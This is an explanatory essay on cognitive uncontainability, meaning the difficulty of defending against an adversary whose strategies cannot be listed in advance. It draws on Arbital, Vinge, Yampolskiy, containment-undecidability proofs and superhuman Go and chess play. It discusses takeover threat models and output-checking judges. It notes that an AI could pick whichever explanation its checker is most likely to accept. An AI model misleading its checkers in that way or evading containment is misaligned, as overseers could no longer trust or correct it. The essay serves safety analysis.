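# Cognitive Uncontainability: Defending Against an Adversary Whose Strategies Cannot Be Listed in Advance

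## What cognitive uncontainability means and where the idea comes from

Cognitive uncontainability is a term from AI safety for the problem of defending against an opponent who can outthink you. People who plan a defence usually list the attacks they expect and work out an answer to each. The list may cover most of what the opponent could try if it is about as clever and knowledgeable as the planners, but an opponent that thinks far better than they do may well choose something that nobody wrote down.

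The opponent people mostly have in mind is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Writers who list the dangers of such systems know their lists are incomplete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that very fast AI progress could bring, and ends that list with "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". Including that last item is sensible, but it doesn't help defenders much, because they can't stockpile anything against an unknown technology the way a health ministry can stockpile vaccine against smallpox.

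### Boards, rooms and rich domains

The standard definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when the people facing it can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. A domain is the setting in which the agent acts, including its rules and possible actions.

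Yudkowsky's example is a novice playing a top chess program. The program is uncontainable on the board because the novice can't imagine everything it might do there. It is still perfectly containable in the room, since the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Whether the program is uncontainable therefore depends on the domain.

In some domains, anyone can contain an adversary of any intelligence. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each blank, X or O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, including impossible ones. A person who has learned a few basic rules can play it perfectly. No opponent, however intelligent, can do better than draw against that person, because there is no undiscovered strategy to find.

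Chess, unlike tic-tac-toe, is what Arbital calls a *rich* domain. Its entry *rich domain* gives two conditions, both relative to the observer's intelligence. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for the observer to find all the best ones, and the known workings of the domain don't let the observer easily rule outcomes out. The entry joins the conditions with "and". *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, joins them with "or", which seems better, since otherwise it is unclear whether chess qualifies. The rules of chess are fully known and do exclude some outcomes (a bishop never leaves the colour it started on), but people can't search the possible strategies well enough to find all the best ones.

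Size alone doesn't make a domain rich, though. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, richness depends on whether more thinking keeps turning up improvements on the best strategy so far. On a vast flat plain with a single peak and no slope leading towards it, an advanced agent might do no better than a human at finding the peak. Guessing a long random password is close to this, because the space of guesses is enormous and intelligence doesn't improve the odds of a correct guess.

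A genius would of course try to steal the password, which makes it hard to divide problems neatly into domains. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that no chess book covers, such as annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, switching the pieces when they aren't looking, paying off the referees, or shooting somebody. Even tic-tac-toe is open to such strategies when it is played in the physical world against a physical opponent. Yudkowsky imagines a computer that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face. The *rich domain* entry therefore ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than Go played as pure logic.

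The radio example has a real precedent, described below. The general argument behind the list, that nearly everything in the world is entangled with nearly everything else, is weaker than it seems, because an agent needs effects it can isolate and steer. A pebble thrown on Earth tugs on the Moon, but the same Arbital entry concedes that nobody can use this to control the Moon. The entry's rule of thumb is to treat any superintelligence as having at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable, unless its options are about as simple as those of a machine that only reports which statements have proofs in standard set theory. The entry doesn't derive the one-in-three figure, and the rule works better as a way of putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that a domain is narrow.

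### The air conditioner

A strategy can surprise someone in two ways, and Yudkowsky distinguishes them with a story about a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house.

Suppose a visitor proposes to cool a house by running water from the nearby river over surfaces inside it. The householder may never have thought of this, but they know that river water is cool and that cool things cool other things, so they can see why the plan would work once they hear it. This is weak uncontainability, where the observer wouldn't have found the strategy but already knows all the facts it uses.

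Now suppose the visitor only shows the householder a drawing of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining how it works. The machine uses an electric motor to compress a gas, which heats the gas, then releases that heat outdoors and lets the gas expand, which cools it. The householder knows nothing about electricity or how a gas's pressure affects its temperature, so they could study every line of the drawing and still have no reason to expect a cool room. Yudkowsky calls this strong uncontainability. The strategy relies on facts the observer doesn't know, so the observer wouldn't expect it to work even after seeing the full design.

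The two therefore differ in whether you would recognise the strategy as a good one if somebody showed it to you before it was used. The timing matters because a householder who saw the air conditioner running would be convinced in about a minute.

Against weakly uncontainable strategies, it helps a defender to have more people brainstorm, or to hire outsiders to attack the system and report back, because anyone who thinks of the right idea will know that it's dangerous. But a strongly uncontainable strategy could already be on the defender's list, marked "harmless". Arbital also concludes that observers in this position can't readily set a low upper limit on how well the agent might do. A separate dispute, with serious arguments on both sides, is whether any such strategies remain to be found after several centuries of modern science.

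### Wiener, Vinge, Arbital

The worry is much older than the term. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, published a short article in *Science* titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Its most quoted line, printed under the title, warns of "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Wiener wrote that tic-tac-toe has a complete theory, since each player can contemplate all the possibilities, but that chess, checkers, war and business competition do not.

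Wiener's evidence was the checkers programs of his day, which IBM had developed furthest. These programs scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The learning versions also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit what had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmer, using tactics their opponents called original. They were still clumsy in the endgame, so they were hardly more intelligent than the people they beat.

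Wiener worried most about speed. He allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but pointed out that this understanding could come long after the machine had finished. His worry would apply even if every strategy were of the weak kind, like the one in the river-water example.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Even if Samuel is right, a machine can still surprise its programmer, who can put in a procedure for choosing moves without knowing which moves will result. Samuel's own program was a good example. His objection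 concerns who is responsible for what the machine does, but it doesn't help the programmer list the machine's actions in advance.

Vernor Vinge came to the problem as a fiction writer. In 1962, he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he was in his last year of high school and planning a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. The plot included preliminary experiments on chimpanzees. His younger sister said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. So he put off "the important story, the one with a human hero" and wrote the chimpanzee story, which John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought.

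Vinge never wrote the important story, the one about an enhanced human. He once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge describes the letter in a passage that opens Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. A human author can just about manage an enhanced chimpanzee, but to write an enhanced human, the author has to think of what a character who is supposed to be smarter would think of.

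The defender is in the same position as the novelist, but with more at stake. A novelist can also think of a solution first and then invent a problem that it solves, which the defender can't do.

Vinge later went further, saying at an AI conference in 1982 that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He compared it to a black hole, which lets very little information out. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he explained how this differs from ordinary progress. Mark Twain, brought to the 21st century, would understand it in a day or two, but nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. Strong uncontainability falls between these claims and is easy to confuse with the goldfish's situation. The 11th-century householder is in Twain's position, because the drawing would make sense once somebody taught them about compressed gases. But a defender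 has to act before the attack comes, and is stuck if nobody has taught them by then.

Yudkowsky combined these ideas in his 2015 Arbital entries, which supplied the definitions above. He also named Vinge's principle there, the claim that one can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since anyone who could would be as capable as the agent.

The term reached the academic literature through the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and lost some precision on the way. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) treats cognitive uncontainability as the inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, but unpredictability and uncontainability are not quite the same. In rock-paper-scissors, you can't predict your opponent's next throw, but you can list all three options, and a defence against all three would be complete. A defender facing an uncontainable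 opponent has a worse problem, because any list of the opponent's options is incomplete.

### Surprise without superiority

Because the definition is relative to an observer, a chess engine that is uncontainable for a novice may be less so for a grandmaster. The 21st century is uncontainable for the 11th, even though human brains did not improve in between. The observer can also be the more capable party. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could be worse than humans overall and still surprise them if it searches a part of a rich domain where humans don't usually look. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

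The radio is one of these anecdotes. Evolutionary algorithms generate many candidate designs at random, keep the ones that score best, vary those and repeat. One such algorithm, working on a clock circuit, arrived at an arrangement of transistors that worked as a radio. No engineer would call that process clever. It contained no concept of a radio, so nothing in it excluded radios when the task was to build a clock. The *rich domain* entry includes this example because the algorithm also got outside the domain its designers thought they had given it.

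A blind search can stumble on a surprising move, so such a move is weak evidence of a superior mind. A defender's list of possible strategies can therefore fail well before anything like superintelligence exists. But a blind search that finds one odd trick is a much smaller threat than an opponent that can produce such tricks whenever it needs them.

### Two claims

The argument has since reached a general audience through a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that humanity would by default lose control of a superhuman AI. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to counter or contain such systems "a dicey affair". According to a review in Lawfare, the questions the book leaves open include whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed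 in overthrowing humanity.

Much of that question depends on two claims. The first is that defenders cannot list all the options of an opponent that outthinks them. If this is right, any defence that works by blocking listed attacks leaves others unblocked, and so does any programme of defensive acceleration (developing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology) that chooses what to develop from such a list.

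The other claim is that physics and missing information limit the opponent's options, whether or not anyone can list them. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people can still make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, and that they could start by ruling out whatever violates the laws of physics. Missing information may rule out more options. According to the research group AI Impacts, nobody can predict the path of a pinball for more than about 12 bounces, even after measuring its starting position to the width of an atom.

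The two claims are compatible, just as we can know that 2 isn't between 0 and 1 without being able to list every number that is. A defender needs to know whether the adversary's options within the bounds still include a way to win, and how far to trust those bounds, given that the 11th-century householder would have drawn some too.

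## Why one can predict a smarter player's victory but not its moves

Defenders who can't list an opponent's options may still be able to predict who will win. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. A club player facing it could be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict its 15th move. Vinge's principle describes this inability to predict a smarter player's moves.

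If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the move you predicted on each turn. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, there must be positions in which you can't predict its move.

(Arbital dates Deep Blue's victory to 1996. In that year's match, according to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Deep Blue won the first game but Kasparov won the match 4–2.)

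Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* attaches two conditions to the claim that a person can't predict a smarter player's moves. The domain must be too complicated for perfect play, because someone who already plays perfect tic-tac-toe has nothing to gain by copying anyone. The person must also make the prediction without a machine's help. Under those conditions, Deep Blue's programmers could no longer foresee its moves once they had made it a better player than themselves, but they still knew that it searched for moves that led towards won positions.

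### The drive to the airport

People can often predict a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will go at any intersection, but you know it will end up at the airport. If your friend lived in another part of the city, every turn might be different, and you would still predict the same destination. Vingean uncertainty is a stronger form of this combination, in which you become less sure of an agent's next action and more sure of the final outcome as the agent gets more capable.

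One reader commented that this isn't strange, because a thermostat does the same. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader has a point, since the thermostat and the driver both get steady results by adjusting their actions to whatever happens. But anyone who knew the room's temperature could predict what the thermostat would do next. With Deep Blue, you can see the whole board and still not know what move it will make, because you can't work out what follows from the position.

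Yudkowsky also imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only the probability he gives to Kasparov winning.

Chess players put numbers on such beliefs with Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

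1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A gap of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, 400 points to about 0.91, and 800 points to about 0.99. (This isn't quite a 99% chance of winning, since over 100 games, 98 wins and 2 draws produce the same score as 99 wins and a loss.) The gap is the only input, so you can use the formula without knowing how either player plays. But someone must first measure the ratings from games the players have already finished.

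### RandomBlue

It's tempting to think that if you can't predict a player's moves, you might as well treat them as random. A thought experiment in Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty shows why that's a mistake. (Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) had an earlier version, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue.)

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each of them 5%. This forecast is well calibrated, meaning that the things to which you give 5% happen 5% of the time, because exactly one of the 20 moves happens. Readers of the 2008 essay complained that this is an easy way to be calibrated, and they were right. If you know that a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a forecast of 50–50 is calibrated in the same sense but leaves out nearly everything you know.

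RandomBlue is a hypothetical player that picks each move by drawing at random from your forecast of Deep Blue's move. It has a 5% chance of making each of the 20 moves, so your forecast of its next move is the same as your forecast of Deep Blue's. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue will soon leave its queen where you can take it.

The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If your forecasts for two players agree in every position, you should therefore give yourself the same chance of beating each of them. You can expect different results only because you can't do the calculation. With 20 options a turn, one player's 40 turns allow 20⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10⁵², even ignoring the replies. Somebody who could work through them all would discover that their forecasts implied an easy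 win over Deep Blue, see that this was absurd, and change the forecasts. The rest of us hold inconsistent beliefs about the moves and the result, and our belief about the result is the better one.

How well RandomBlue plays depends on the forecasts it draws from. One reader of the 2008 essay proposed a version that draws from Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves, and expected it to easily beat both Yudkowsky and the random player built from Yudkowsky's forecasts. If your forecasts put 100% on Deep Blue's actual move every time, your RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue, as in the copying argument.

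### When the opponent does something odd

If you give every move a 5% probability, no move surprises you more than any other. But suppose you know a little chess, and you give a 60% probability to Deep Blue recapturing a piece and 1% to it giving up its queen for a pawn. If it then gives up the queen, you are more surprised than if it had recaptured.

Deep Blue estimates its prospects after each possible move and picks the move with the highest estimate, so it must have rated the queen sacrifice above the recapture and every other move. Perhaps all the other moves were worse than you thought. More likely, the sacrifice is much better than you thought, since that requires you to have misjudged only one move. Either way, Deep Blue has found something you missed, and you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you than you did before the sacrifice.

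If RandomBlue gives up its queen, you learn only that a 1-in-100 draw came up. You have no new reason to doubt your judgment that the move was bad, so you can take the queen.

To read a strange move correctly, then, you have to know which kind of player made it, and Kasparov seems to have got this wrong in 1997. Near the end of the first game Deep Blue was clearly losing. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, recalled in a 2014 broadcast on UALR Public Radio that it was calculating a move to prolong the game as long as possible when, at the last second, it switched to a completely different one. ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move* attributes the episode to a bug. Kasparov won the game, but afterwards he studied the move with his own chess computer. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, he concluded that the apparent blunder showed how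 deeply the machine was thinking. He had taken a RandomBlue move for a Deep Blue move. The writer Nate Silver has argued that this badly shook his confidence, and he didn't win another game in the match. (The move that led him to accuse IBM's team of cheating came in the second game, and that one was good.)

Like Kasparov, a defender who sees a capable AI do something apparently stupid usually can't tell from that one action whether it is a malfunction or the start of something clever.

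### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Yampolskiy turned the copying argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof shows that any human forecaster will get at least one decision wrong, but not how many, or whether the errors will matter. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey Yampolskiy himself wrote with Brcic, marks the proof as not rigorous and questions its definition of "superhuman". It also raises the question of how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough. A defender needs that answer, since imperfect prediction covers a wide range of accuracy.

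Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. In chess openings they do much better. A writer on the chess site Lichess used records of earlier games to calculate the uncertainty of each move in a game between Magnus Carlsen and Teimour Radjabov. At the most uncertain point, Black had three moves that were about equally popular. Three equally likely moves carry about 1.6 bits of uncertainty (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), compared with 4.3 bits for 20 equally likely moves. The forecasts work because grandmasters study the same openings, and a superhuman player might depart from the recorded moves sooner than they do.

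You can also predict the type of action a smarter player will take without predicting the specific action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected economic rationality to make competing superintelligences predictable in some respects. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If they saw superconducting cables in it, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, because that is useful for almost any purpose. Similarly, a defender can guess that a hostile AI will want computers and electricity, and can guard those without knowing the rest of its plan.

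With enough time, even exact prediction is possible. As a reader commented under Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle, you could carry out Deep Blue's program on paper, line by line, and arrive at its exact move. This isn't very practical. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors managed about 11 billion arithmetic operations a second, so at one operation a second you would need some 360 years to reproduce one second of their work. A second computer running the same program could keep up, but it would have to be as capable as your opponent, so predicting a dangerous AI this way would mean running a second dangerous AI.

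### Finding a move and checking it

You don't always have to predict a strategy to deal with it, because checking a strategy can be much easier than finding one. A weak player might study a board for an hour without finding a forced checkmate in three moves. If somebody points it out, the same player can go through the possible replies and confirm that it works. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't apply here, because the player checking the move doesn't have to come up with it.

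*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety design that checks an AI's outputs, so nobody has to foresee them. A function called the judge accepts or rejects each output before it reaches the world. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge is sure to accept.

The hard part is writing the judge. Someone who understands why a plan would be harmful can write a rule against it, and such rules cover many weakly uncontainable strategies. But an 11th-century householder couldn't have written a judge that recognised an air conditioner from its drawing.

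Asking the AI to explain its plan helps less than one might hope. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a complete record of the AI's computation would be too much for the checker to follow, and that many simpler explanations will fit the same decision. An AI seeking approval can offer whichever explanation the checker is most likely to accept, and the more it knows about the checker, the better it will choose. The checker must also see the plan before it takes effect. A laboratory can make its own system submit plans for approval, but an opponent outside its control has no reason to do so.

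### Can a program predict harm?

Yampolskiy's proof concerns decisions, while *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) concerns the prediction of outcomes. It proves that no procedure, Harm(R, D), can take any program R and any input D and always answer correctly, in a finite time, whether running R on D will harm people. The proof rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

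For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then, if T stops, does something that harms people. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops on I, so anyone who had Harm could use it to learn whether T stops. Turing showed that no program can determine this for every program and input, so Harm is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it does not depend on how intelligent T is, so the result applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligences. To connect the result with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

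The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, objected within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable. Mathematicians have no procedure that settles every mathematical statement, but they can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could likewise study the one program they intend to run, and could build it so that it doesn't execute arbitrary other programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

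This objection seems right, and Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of it. They accept that approximate methods could make the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never zero, and that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should) works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They answer that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. That may well be true, but Turing's theorem doesn't establish it.

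Melo and colleagues describe what a restricted system might look like. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation, so it always stops. In principle, you could try every possible input and check whether the judge accepts each output. Some AI agents run such a network in a loop until it signals that it has finished, which removes the guarantee that the system will stop. A counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps restores that guarantee.

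The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so nobody will ever try them all. Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into regions in which the network behaves simply and checking those instead. CSER also warns that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees, even if no theorem rules out foreseeing them.

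### What you need to know to predict the winner

To make the airport prediction, you had to know that your friend wanted you to catch your flight, could plan a route, and knew the city. There also had to be a road to the airport. Similarly, to predict that a smarter player will win, you need to know its goal, be sure of a real gap in ability, and have reason to think the game is winnable. In chess, the rules set the goal, ratings measure the gap, and both players start with the same pieces. In tic-tac-toe, even a smarter player can't beat someone who plays properly.

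Outside games, the goal may be uncertain. Yampolskiy notes that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes a proof that an observer can't separate an agent's goals from how it plans using behaviour alone, even by favouring the simplest explanation. Somebody who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player, or a good one who is letting a child win. A defender could therefore be confident that a superintelligence would achieve its goal and still not know what the world would look like afterwards.

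A superintelligence is by definition more capable than its human opponents. For any existing AI, people have to measure the gap in ability, which may be large in one domain and absent in another. Nobody can look up the rating difference between humanity and a superintelligence, because the two have never played each other.

The most uncertain of the three is whether the game is winnable. The Elo formula describes players who start with the same pieces, and even an 800-point advantage isn't enough for a player who starts with too few. An AI with no army, no factories and no legal standing would start far behind. It might still have a way to win, but you can't infer that from its being smarter. Anyone who says "I can't tell you how it would win, only that it would" is reasoning like a club player predicting a win for Deep Blue, but the club player has seen Deep Blue win from the same starting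 position.

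## What superhuman Go and chess moves looked like to human experts

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, won a Go match in Seoul 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. One of its moves became the standard example of a machine doing something that experts hadn't imagined.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them completely. The rules are short and both players can see the whole board, so the experts' surprise didn't come from hidden information.

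### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. On move 37 it played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to a white stone near the edge of the board, on the side facing the centre. Shoulder hits are normal on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. By conventional reckoning, this lets the opponent take too much secure territory along the edge in return for influence in the centre that may never be worth anything.

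One commentator said "I think we're seeing an original move" and checked his screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that week that some onlookers thought the move was a glitch. A participant in the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* said the commentary went from "misclick" to "this is known to be bad" to puzzled acceptance. Lee took 15 minutes to reply and lost the game.

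After the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The estimate came from a part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves from records of expert games. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone who knew nothing about Go and considered every point equally likely would have put the chance at 1 in 325, about thirty times higher. Much of what an expert knows is which moves to ignore, and here that knowledge made the right move harder to foresee.

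### How AlphaGo came to play it

The part that forecast human moves was a neural network called the policy network. A second one, the value network, had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself, and it estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo combined them in a search that tried out sequences of moves many thousands of times. At each step, the search followed the move with the highest value of

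Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found after that move, and P is the probability the policy network gives that move. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried that move, and c is a constant.

At first the search mostly tries the moves a human would, because P dominates. But each visit to a popular move raises its n and shrinks its bonus, while the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing with √N. The search can therefore eventually try a move with a P of 1 in 10,000, and from then on that move's results matter more and more. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move the search has tried most often.

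Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, concluded that AlphaGo probably learned the high value of move 37 in self-play. Q combined the value network's estimates with the results of quick playouts to the end of the game, but the playouts also used a policy learned from human moves. Training involved a lot of randomness, and a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have explored such moves. Bailey also found nothing in the published design to guarantee that the search tries every legal move at least once. DeepMind's engineers couldn't have known before the match whether AlphaGo would play move 37.

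Bailey didn't find the novelty itself very surprising. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, and it would have been stranger if millions of games of self-play had produced only the kinds of moves people already made.

### Move 78

After losing the first three games, Lee played a surprising move of his own in the fourth. On move 78, he wedged a white stone between black ones in the middle of the board. Google gave this move a 1 in 10,000 chance as well. AlphaGo had been ahead, but it replied badly, and Lee won his only game of the match. The move soon became known as the Touch of God, and the London Review of Books (2016) described it as probably the most talked-about move in the history of Go.

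As the formula above suggests, a search guided by forecasts of human play spends little effort on a reply forecast to be that unlikely, so AlphaGo had probably done very little work on the position it now faced. In June 2016 Aja Huang of DeepMind reported that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program now answered move 78 correctly and kept its lead. If so, the move wasn't good enough to win against the best reply. It worked because AlphaGo had barely searched it, which is how a weaker player can surprise a stronger one.

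### What the professionals learned

Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, citing *Wired*, says his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 by the following March. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that other professionals began by copying AlphaGo's openings in tournaments, although nobody fully understood how some of them led to a win. The players were not yet winning consistently with these openings, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow the openings up.

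The best evidence on what happened next comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program that anyone can download, to score 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. A move scored 97 out of 100 if it left the player with a win rate 3 percentage points lower than KataGo's preferred move would have.

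Move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Ordinary moves improved by an average of 0.60 points, which adds up over the 30 such moves each player makes in a game. Shin and colleagues also looked at novel moves, the first move in each game to create a sequence not found in earlier records. Before superhuman AI, novel moves scored 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they improved by 0.52 points more than other moves, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game, even though the growing archive of games should have made novel moves come later.

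The improvement doesn't seem to come only from memorising what the machines played. When Shin and colleagues dropped the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed it. So did moves made just after an opponent had left the recommended line, where a memorised sequence is no use. But the study used KataGo to rate the moves, which is a weakness because professionals who study with such programs may pick up the programs' mistakes along with their insights. The timing also doesn't prove that AI caused the change, though it's hard to think of another possible cause that arrived in 2016.

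In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match he played with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, thought that Shin had calculated better than the program but lacked its judgement. Shin could read out two lines that both seemed to leave him winning by 7 to 9 points, but he had no reliable way to tell which was better.

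KataGo started the first game of the match with a move so odd that Shin Jinseo took it as an attempt to exploit him. He played too defensively, then too aggressively, and lost. In the second game, KataGo started a very complicated corner sequence that a human could hardly have solved at the board, but Shin Jinseo had already memorised the answers from KataGo.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

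AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, taught itself chess without seeing any human games, but McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its network in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already know and tried to teach them to people.

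When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v, such that the product v·z is high when the concept is present. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected, and required that

v·z(chosen) ≥ v·z(rejected)

at every step along the way. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) Among all the lists that satisfied this, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and strips out irrelevant information.

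This produced many candidates, most of them useless. To test a candidate, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in the relevant positions less than 20% of the time, trained it on some examples, and checked whether it improved on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because these could be described equally well in terms of human games or AlphaZero's own games.

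Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They first solved a set unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
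| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, waited for Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, which justified a detour that seems to waste a move. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, though with no immediate gain. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn hadn't moved. Chess players know about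 provoking weaknesses and about sacrificing queens, but they hadn't thought of combining them like this.

The experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had already learned. Many of the discarded candidates were probably trivial, but some may have been too hard to teach. Stronger play may also rely on ideas less like human ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different chess program of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which drive its better play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

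### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Shin Jinseo needed a head start and superb play to beat KataGo, but a much weaker player can beat it without either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to see how it would respond.

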